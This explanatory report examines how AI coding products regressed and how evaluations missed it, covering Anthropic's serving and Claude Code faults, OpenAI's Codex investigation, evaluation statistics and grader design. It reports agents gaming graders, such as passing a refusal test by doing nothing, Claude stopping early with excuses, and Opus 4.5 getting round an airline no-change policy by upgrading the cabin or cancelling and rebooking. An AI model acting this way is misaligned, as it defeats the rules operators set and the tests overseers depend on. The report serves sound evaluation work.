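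The evidence for this last bug varies by model. Anthropic observed it directly in Claude Haiku 3.5. The company removed the new code from Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the bug. It also removed the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model.

So users were right that Claude had got worse, though not every complaint was correct. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults explains a complaint about Opus 4.1 from mid-August. The company also denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the three faults is detailed and includes some of the code, but outsiders have only its word for the denial.

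### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before it changes its serving systems. Engineers also do spot checks and try changes on a small group of users first. The company admits that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Suppose the corruption fault puts a stray character into a line of code, and the agent runs the program, sees an error, and repairs the line. A grader that checks only whether the finished code works will pass the attempt, even though the user watched the agent make a stupid mistake and had to wait for the fix.

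Another reason the tests missed the problems is that Anthropic ran them regularly, but not continuously on the production systems that answer users. A test run on a healthy server, no matter how many tasks it includes, cannot detect that the traffic system is sending other users' requests to the wrong place.

Engineers would normally find such a fault by reading the bad conversations, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they can see users' chats with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The reports they received were contradictory because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

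In an incident notice of September 9, part of *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the first two bugs it resolved. It was then still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of models with a known problem.

### How a rare fault disappears in an average

Even a test run on the production systems could have missed the routing fault, because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the average. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the success rates in this example are hypothetical. If each task is a single request, and Claude succeeds at 60 percent of tasks on a healthy server and 30 percent on a wrong one, a misrouted request is half as likely to succeed. But if only 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the average success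 rate falls by 0.008 × 30, or 0.24 points, from 60 percent to 59.76.

The number of trials needed to detect a drop of that size follows from the planning formula that Miller gives. For two separate sets of pass-or-fail trials, it comes to roughly

n ≈ 15.7 · p(1 − p)/d²

In this formula, n is the number of trials for each version, p is the usual success rate, and d is the drop in that rate, with p and d written as fractions. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop, and the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both versions' scores. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.0024, n is about 650,000 trials for each version.

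| What the test samples | Share of requests misrouted | Drop in average success | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic in early August | 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 650,000 |
| All traffic in the worst hour | 16% | 4.8 points | about 1,600 |
| The wrong servers only | 100% | 30 points | about 40 |

The formula squares the drop, so a fault that affects one twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many trials to detect. The drop also depends on the assumed severity. If success on the wrong servers fell only to 50 percent, every figure in the last column would be about nine times as large.

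Pairing the results task by task reduces these numbers. How much it helps depends on how often results change for no important reason. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, measured this at Amazon on a suite of about 25,000 questions. They ran a small Llama model twice without changing anything, then with different serving software, on a single chip, and on older hardware. Rounding errors added up, and 1.3 to 2.8 percent of the results flipped between right and wrong, though in theory none of these changes should matter. The flips in each direction almost canceled out.

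If 2 percent of results flip, a paired test needs about 27,000 questions to detect the 0.24-point drop, which is large but feasible. Coding agents are less predictable. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of versions A and B, 17 percent of the tasks changed result, and at that rate a paired test would need about 230,000 tasks to detect the same drop.

Kübler and colleagues also found a way to shorten such tests. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, cannot reveal a small decline, so they recommend removing it. They ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness added and found that 5,604 never flipped between right and wrong. Removing these cut the set nearly in half but preserved 86 to 89 percent of the flips that appeared when they tested two compressed versions of the model. The shortened set is better for detecting a decline, though it is no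 longer suitable for reporting how good the model is.

On about 20,000 of the suite's questions, they could flag a drop as small as 0.3 points in a larger Llama model that stored part of its working data at lower precision. The evidence for that drop was modest, because an unchanged model would do as badly about once in 40 tries on their main test, and their rule raises an alarm if any one of three tests finds a drop. A heavily compressed version of the same model scored 18 percent instead of 57, a drop too large to need a statistical test. It lost much less when they spot-checked it in other software, so they suspected a bug in the serving program. Anthropic's routing fault was harder to detect than a fault that affects every request, because most requests were fine.

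### Testing the systems that users reach

After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This would fix the worst weakness, but the table shows that it isn't enough. A test routed like any user's request will land on a wrong server 0.8 percent of the time, so the tester again needs 650,000 trials. Continuous evaluation is useful when the tester can direct tasks to each group of servers, or at least record which server handled each one, and then compare the groups. Forty trials per group would be enough to catch the assumed fault, but a company that compares dozens of groups every day needs a stricter threshold, or it will spend its time investigating false alarms.

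Anthropic also said it had built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. Three changes that passed the company's tests still caused problems with Claude Code in March and April 2026.

Some serving faults are easier to find without grading any answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. He objected that Anthropic responded by relying even more on evaluations. He has a good point about the compiler fault, because arithmetic can show whether a function returns the most likely token, and one wrong result proves that the function is broken. But the bug appeared only under certain conditions, so a unit test would have had to reproduce the right batch size and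 configuration. Counting the short requests that reached the long-context servers might have been enough to find the routing fault. For the corruption fault, Anthropic did add a direct check, which looks for unexpected characters before a change goes out.

Outsiders can't direct tests to particular servers, but they can cheaply monitor a model for signs of change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the prompt "x", request one token, and record the probabilities that the provider reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers average several requests and test whether the averages have changed by more than the usual variation. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single additional step of training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour costs 14 cents a year,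 compared with $332 for a method that asks 100 algebra questions.

The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. A change may be harmless, such as a switch to a new chip, or even an improvement, so someone must still run an evaluation to find out whether the answers got worse. The method also works only on services that report probabilities, and 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway did so. It would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in early August, because it averages over ten requests, which would seldom include a misrouted one.

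### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming. The Codex team saw no sign of a decline in its own use of the product or in its main business figures. It still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate the complaints, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the results on October 31.

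The team first added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had produced it, a kind of access Anthropic's engineers had lacked. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees onto the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 of the switches that turn features on for some users and off for others. Then a small group spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

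| Suspected cause | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which the team removed |
| Repeated summarizing of long sessions | Worse results as the number of summaries in a session grew |
| Versions of the Codex program since 0.40 | No regression reported; version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Web search | No contribution to a regression |
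| Two months of changes to the prompts | No contribution to a regression |
| A bug in how Codex picks tokens | Answers that switched language midway, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Changes in how requests reach the model | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
| Slow responses | No general slowdown, but some retries with ever longer time limits |
| Failed file edits | Some cases in which the model deleted a file and created it again |

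The team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used Codex.

Summarizing long conversations can make a product worse for its users even if nobody releases a worse version. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, Codex asks the model to summarize it and starts again from the summary. This loses details, and summarizing a summary loses more. The share of sessions that used this feature was growing. As an invented example, suppose Codex succeeds in 60 percent of sessions without a summary and 45 percent of those with one. If the share of sessions with summaries rises from 10 to 30 percent, overall success falls from 58.5 to 55.5 percent, although the model and the program have not changed. A tester who ran the same short tasks every week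 would not see this decline. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning to keep conversations short.

OpenAI's team supported the hardware finding with evaluations on each type of machine and with a statistical model trained to predict, from the details of people's requests, whether they would keep using Codex. The evaluations are the better evidence, since people stop using a product for many reasons. But a team that tests many possible causes is likely to flag a harmless one by chance. If 20 harmless factors each have an independent 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. OpenAI described the effect as slight and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was real, though retiring the machines was sensible either way.

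The explanations that the team ruled out are equally hard to judge, because Tibo does not say how many tasks the evaluations contained or how large a loss they could have missed. For example, if the bug that switched languages likewise cut success from 60 to 30 percent in 0.25 percent of sessions, it would lower the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that would take more than six million trials per version. The team found this bug in the code and then matched it to users' reports.

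At both companies, evaluations were most useful once someone had a specific suspicion. Those suspicions came mostly from users and from engineers reading code, because routine testing had not detected the problems. OpenAI ran evaluations that each tested one possible cause. The results supported the explanations about hardware and summaries and counted against those about web search and prompts. At Anthropic, better evaluations could distinguish a working system from a broken one once engineers knew roughly what kind of fault to look for.

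### The fault a user reported in January 2026

Ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings, a user found another fault, which had been in Codex throughout the investigation. OpenAI develops the Codex program in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code and reporting bugs, so anyone can inspect much of the history.

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI accepted a change meant to make Codex more secure, and released it the next day in version 0.43.0. Among other things, the change deleted settings that tell programs where to find shared libraries (collections of ready-made code), so any program Codex started lacked those settings too. This made no difference on most computers, but on some machines set up for scientific computing or graphics-chip work, programs could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and silently fell back on slow ones. The user who traced the fault, johnzfitch, reports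 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (2026) that one matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24, and that some work on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower.

johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI accepted a repair the next day. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) confirms slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanks the user by name. The note that accompanies OpenAI's *fix* explains that the company had added the protection because it seemed prudent, without a known security problem in mind. It also cites an earlier user report of the same trouble.

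This discovery does not overturn OpenAI's main conclusion. The fault appeared about two weeks after complaints began to increase, so it cannot have caused the initial increase. It affected only people whose machines relied on those settings, and it slowed the programs that Codex ran but did not make the model's reasoning worse. Nobody has shown how many of the October complaints came from it.

The fault weakens one of the negative results. The team evaluated every version from 0.40 onward, including versions from before and after the change, and reported no regression. Most likely its test machines did not need the deleted settings, or its graders checked whether the code was correct but not how long it took to run. The result therefore applies to tasks and computers like those in the test, not to a researcher training a model on a university cluster. The fault may also explain some of the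 retries with longer time limits, which OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence. An agent whose programs suddenly run ten times slower would have good reason to allow them more time. johnzfitch lists timeouts among the fault's effects, but nobody has published a check of the sessions with those retries.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that users usually blame the model when an agent gets worse. To find out how much the surrounding software matters, the researchers kept one model fixed and ran it with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent similar to Codex, on 50 tasks from a standard set of software bugs. The success rate did not improve significantly from the earliest releases to the latest, while the later ones used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With 50 tasks, a comparison of any two releases can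 miss substantial differences in success rate. If 17 percent of the tasks change result, only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more would be reliably detectable. The increase in tokens and tool calls is easier to measure, and it would make the agent slower and more expensive for users. Every specific regression the researchers documented had passed the project's automated checks.

johnzfitch suggests a simple addition to the checks for Codex, a test that programs started by the agent receive the user's settings. It would need no model and no statistics, and it would have failed on the first faulty release. The developers would have had to run it on the finished product, however, because the security change did not apply to the debug builds that programmers use while working on the code.

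## Claude Code in March and April 2026: three changes that passed the tests

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse for many users, although the models behind it had not changed. The faults were in the scaffold, so programmers who called the models directly were unaffected. The faults of 2025, by contrast, had been in the systems that serve Claude. Some customers canceled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

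In late April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
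| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

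### Lower reasoning effort

Claude can reason in writing before it acts, and an effort setting in Claude Code roughly controls how much it reasons. More reasoning usually produces better work, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

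In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but was much faster on most tasks and avoided the occasional very long waits. The company made medium the default on March 4 and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Their reports were consistent with the small drop in quality that the tests had found, but the tests could not show whether the time saved was worth that drop.

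Anthropic has not published the figures, but a hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose high effort succeeds on 62 percent of tasks and takes six minutes per task, while medium succeeds on 60 percent and takes three. Medium saves three minutes per task but causes two more failures per hundred tasks, so it is better only if the user loses less than 150 minutes (3 ÷ 0.02) to each failure. A programmer who requests small edits and reads each one may lose five minutes, while someone who leaves several agents working unattended in a large codebase may lose a day.

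Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. Most users kept it even after Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave defaults alone. One programmer replied to Cherny that they had learned of the change only after the output "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day of work. The complaints are also a biased sample, since users who liked the faster tool had little reason to post. An A/B test of the two defaults, comparing how much work each group had to redo, would have been better evidence. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

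### Deleted reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available on later turns. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, Anthropic's servers store a temporary copy (a cache) and discard it after a period of inactivity. A user who came back after an hour therefore had to wait while the servers processed the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make this cheaper and faster. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to keeping everything.

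Because of a bug, the change kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their cached copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

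The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by employees. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and automated tests usually run without a pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week of investigation to confirm the cause.

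Some customers often left sessions idle. Willison (2026) often works in sessions he has left for a while. He had 11 sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Test sessions modeled on real use, including pauses, would have been more likely to trigger the bug. A tester could check for it without grading Claude's work, by simulating an idle hour, sending several messages and counting the blocks of reasoning in each request. The count should grow from one message to the next, but with the bug it would stay at one.

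Anthropic later asked Claude to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code contained a serious bug. We can't tell from this how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on harmless changes.

### The word limits

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

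In response to the complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations of the system prompt, removing individual lines, on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the word limits lowered performance by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The original evaluations were too narrow to detect the drop (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic does not say what the more revealing evaluation measured. One plausible explanation for the harm is that the limit, meant to give the reader less to read, also shortened the agent's planning, because an agent uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what to do next.

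Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the evidence was, because Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran, how many tasks they contained, or whether 3 percent means three percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about as many questions as Miller's 969. One of several evaluations may also show a drop by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when the same drop appears in two models. The evidence didn't have to be very strong, because removing an instruction about style would do little harm, while leaving a harmful one in place affects every user.

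Ablating a 40-line prompt line by line requires 41 versions, and at 969 questions each, that is nearly 40,000 trials per model. Even then, the method can miss lines that do harm together. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, removing either one may make no difference, and the tester may wrongly conclude that both are harmless. This could easily have happened here, since Anthropic says the word limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

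### An audit of one team's sessions

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, so users could look for evidence themselves. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub based on thousands of these transcripts. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. His text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from his data, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

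The audit measured how Claude worked, and by every measure below it had become more careless.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

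A benchmark's pass rate can miss all of this, because Claude often fixes its mistakes in time to pass. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) argues that such small losses accumulate in long sessions even when benchmark scores look normal.

Even with so many tool calls, the comparison between periods is less reliable than it looks, because the team's work changed along with the tool. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, though he typed about as many prompts as before. The sample from the good period is also small. If 72 edits to unread files were 6.2 percent of the total, there were only about 1,160 edits in those two weeks, compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and March 23.

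The audit's most quoted figure is even weaker evidence. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude making excuses or stopping early, which searched for phrases such as "known limitation" and "good stopping point". It caught 173 cases in 17 days after March 8 and none before. But he had added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the audit describes the script as unnecessary in the good period. If the script wasn't running then, the lack of earlier cases means little. Searching the old transcripts for the same phrases would give a fair comparison.

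The dates are a further difficulty, because the number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed. The audit also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become 67 percent shorter by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code's switch to adaptive thinking when Opus 4.6 launched that month would have affected this, since the model now decided how long to reason on each turn. He also corrected the audit by explaining that only the display had changed when reasoning disappeared from the saved transcripts in March. Because the audit's good period began before Opus 4.6 came out, some of the difference may come from the change of model.

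Cherny suggested a higher effort setting. Laurenzo answered that her team had already tried the maximum without improvement, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. Cherny then conceded that adaptive thinking had given some turns no reasoning, and recommended turning it off. In replies to Cherny, one user reported that turning it off made a huge difference, while another reported that poor results soon returned.

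The dates in the audit do not align closely with Anthropic's account, although InfoQ finds that the symptoms do. If Laurenzo's team was already using maximum effort, the lower default did not affect it. The word limits came two weeks after the data ended. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of the data, and may help explain why interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between March 24 and April 1. Most of the decline in reading happened in February, and adaptive thinking, the new model and the larger workload could each have contributed. Rerunning the February prompts on the code as it was then, with adaptive thinking on and off, would show how much adaptive thinking contributed.

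Another widely shared claim had much less evidence behind it. On April 12, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, which they took as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model, VentureBeat reported. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the results had barely changed, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. The three faults were also inactive on April 12, which fell between the repair of the deletion bug and the introduction of the word limits.

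Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that users had merely grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and had begun to notice its flaws. This may have added to the complaints, but it can't explain the bug that Anthropic found in its code. One way to distinguish a change in users' expectations from a change in the product is to give the product the same tasks every day and check whether its score changes.

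### What a daily benchmark can detect

MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the developers of leading models, set up a tracker of this kind after Anthropic's 2025 faults. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6*, qwesr123 quotes its goal as detecting "statistically significant degradations". Each day the tracker runs the latest release of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that turned out to have faults. It adds no scaffold to Claude Code, so it tests what a customer would use. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that the tracker also records running time, tokens and tool calls, which may change before the pass rate does.

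Fifty tasks a day is a small sample. The table shows what a test of that size can detect, assuming that the trials are independent and that Claude's normal pass rate is known to be exactly 58 percent.

| Period | Trials | 95 percent margin | Drop with an 80 percent chance of detection | Chance of flagging a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | ±13.7 points | 19.5 points | 6% |
| One week | 350 | ±5.2 points | 7.4 points | 21% |
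| 30 days | 1,500 | ±2.5 points | 3.6 points | 65% |

MarginLab's published thresholds for Opus 4.6 are similar, at 13.8 points for a day, 4.8 for a week and 2.3 for 1,400 trials.

In late January 2026, the tracker, which was then testing Opus 4.5, flagged a significant decline. The monthly pass rate was 54 percent, four points below the baseline of 58. Critics objected that MarginLab seemed to treat the baseline as exact, when it too came from a limited number of trials. If the baseline also came from 1,500 trials, the margin for the difference would be 3.5 points and the drop would just exceed it, but if it came from a single week, the margin would be 5.8 points and the drop would be well within it. The public graph began only on January 8, and critics wanted to know how MarginLab had chosen its baseline.

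A researcher who helped create the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would produce 1,500 trials a day, as many as MarginLab collects in a month, at about 30 times the daily cost. MarginLab's existing test would already cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's usage-based prices, so it runs the test on a $200 monthly subscription.

The trials aren't independent, either, since the tracker uses a fixed set of tasks. This can make a change easier to detect. Suppose Claude always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 12, and passes the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58 percent, but only 18 tasks vary, so the daily margin shrinks from 13.7 points to 8.3. But a busy server or a new release of Claude Code can affect all of a day's tasks together, which widens the margin.

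Checking every day also produces false alarms. With the thresholds in the table, an unchanged product has about a 53 percent chance of at least one daily drop in 30 days that looks significant. A drop in the monthly average is therefore a better reason for concern than a drop on a single day.

Soon after the January alarm, a member of the Claude Code team announced that a fault in the scaffold, introduced on January 26, had been rolled back on January 28. That fault cannot explain most of the four-point drop in the tracker's average. To lower a 30-day average by four points, Claude's score would have had to fall by 60 points on each of two days, and it started at only 58. Even if the average covered only the three weeks since January 8 and the fault affected three daily runs, each run would have had to score about 29 points lower. Critics were discussing a daily score of 50 percent, and two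 days at that level would lower a 30-day average by about half a point. The rest of the drop may have come from a baseline that was too high by chance, or from a longer-lasting change that nobody identified.

On April 6, by contrast, while the lower default and the deletion bug were both active, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker was reporting "Nominal". That was weak evidence that the product was healthy. The deletion bug occurred only after an idle hour, which a benchmark task is unlikely to include. The lower default had been in place for a month, but Anthropic's tests had found only a slight loss of quality, possibly less than 3.6 points, the smallest drop that a month of trials can reliably detect. The word limits, introduced later that month, lasted four days. If they had lowered scores on MarginLab's tasks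 by three points, the 200 trials in those days would have had about a 14 percent chance of detecting the drop.

### The new release rules

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will also get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

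The rules for prompts directly address the word limits, if the evaluations include the one that showed the drop. Having employees use the public version should expose some faults earlier, but it might not have exposed the deletion bug, because the display change also hid that bug in most public command-line sessions.

Gradual rollouts are the most promising of these measures, because they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to write a task for. If Anthropic gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days, a difference in workload like the one in Laurenzo's audit is unlikely to distort the comparison. Anthropic still has to choose what to measure. benvanik proposes counting how often users correct Claude with messages such as "no, keep going", and counting interruptions would also work. If users normally interrupt once per 1,000 tool calls,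 detecting a 10 percent increase would take about 1.6 million calls in each group, or seven times as many as the audit covered. The true number would be higher, because calls by the same user are not independent, but a company with Anthropic's traffic could collect that many quickly.

Anthropic's evaluations had shown before the release that the change to reasoning effort reduced quality, so more testing would not have prevented the mistake. The company judged that most users would accept the loss for the sake of speed, and changed its mind only after a month of complaints.

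## How one failure becomes a standing test at Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's tests of Claude Code didn't catch the problem with the word limits because the tasks were too narrow. Developers can't think of every task in advance, but each failure in use gives them a new one. Google and Anthropic both advise turning failures into tests and rerunning those tests when the agent changes.

Suppose someone wrote to an online shop, gave an order number and asked for a refund. The shop's AI agent looked up the order, refunded $60 and sent a friendly reply, but never checked that this person had placed the order. The real customer later complained. The test suite below builds on an outline for a refund task in Anthropic's guide to evaluations.

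### The refund and the refusal

The tester copies the shop's database, adds the order, and has a second model play the person who wants the money. The agent's instructions must contain every rule the test enforces. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. If the shop's policy doesn't specify whether an order number proves identity, one expert may fail the agent while the other blames the policy. The shop then has to settle the rule before anyone can test the agent on it.

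Say the shop decides that customers must confirm a code sent to the email address on the order. The agent succeeds if it confirms the code, refunds $60 once on the right order, and explains what it did. The tester also writes a reference solution, an example attempt that passes every grader, to show that the task is possible and the graders work. It makes sense to run the graders on the transcript of the original incident too, because if they pass it, the test doesn't detect the failure it was written for.

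If this were the only task, an agent could pass by asking for the code and then paying regardless of the answer. So in a matching task, the person gives a wrong code and the agent should refuse to pay. Anthropic needed the same balance when it tested web search in its chat product, because some questions, such as the weather, called for a search and others, such as who founded Apple, did not. Getting this right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

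An agent can pass the refusal task by doing nothing, because that leaves the database exactly as it should be. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, found this problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Yadav instructed the agent to always hand the customer to a human. When a model graded the transcripts, the pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for the airline and 20 for the shop. Checks of the final database showed a drop of 7 points for the airline and none for the shop. The refusal task should therefore also check that the agent asked for the code and told the person why it could not pay.

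### Code, models and people as graders

| Grader | What it checks in the refund task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the database | One refund of $60 on the right order | Whether the agent confirmed the code |
| Code that reads the tool calls | A confirmed code before any payment | A rude or confusing reply |
| A model with a rubric | A clear reply that follows the shop's policy | Errors that the model itself tends to make |
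| A person | A sample of transcripts and verdicts | Anything outside the sample |

The database check alone would have passed the original incident, because the refund went through correctly. The fault is visible in the tool calls, but a grader that only checks that both actions occurred would also pass an agent that issued the refund before asking for the code.

Anthropic generally advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution and checks of the outcome for complex ones. In the refund task, the grader should enforce the order of confirmation and payment because the shop requires that order. It shouldn't matter whether the agent reads the refund policy before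 or after asking for the code.

Outcome checks can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The model scored 95 percent after these faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase came from the scaffold.

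### Calibrating a model grader

Code can't check whether a reply is clear, so developers often use a model to grade clarity and compare its grades with people's. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests agents on legal research, had three attorneys and three candidate grading models mark the same 341 rubric items. The standard was the attorneys' majority decision, which individual attorneys agreed with 83.4 percent of the time.

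Agreement can look high by chance. If 90 of 100 replies are clear, a model that passes everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time without telling good replies from bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. In the example both are 0.9, so κ is 0, while perfect agreement would give 1. The attorneys' κ was 0.644 and the models' ranged from 0.708 to 0.726. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for every model. Many of the models that gave the same verdict when asked again still strongly favored answers in a particular position.

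*Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4 as its grader, partly because its rates of false passes (5.6 percent) and false failures (7.0 percent) were fairly close. Such errors largely cancel out in an average, but a false pass can still hide a payment to a thief. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that model graders disagreed most with people on safety measures, and recommends calibrating each measure separately in each domain. The shop should therefore check the identity rule with code and use the model to grade clarity and tone. Anthropic suggests using a separate model grader for each such quality and letting it answer "Unknown".

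### The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 changed

People still need to read transcripts, because any automatic grader can miss what the person who set it up overlooked. This happened with the flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 "failed" in the airline section of τ²-bench. The policy there prohibits changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin and allowed flight changes on tickets in the higher cabins, so it upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. Elsewhere it canceled a reservation and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification.

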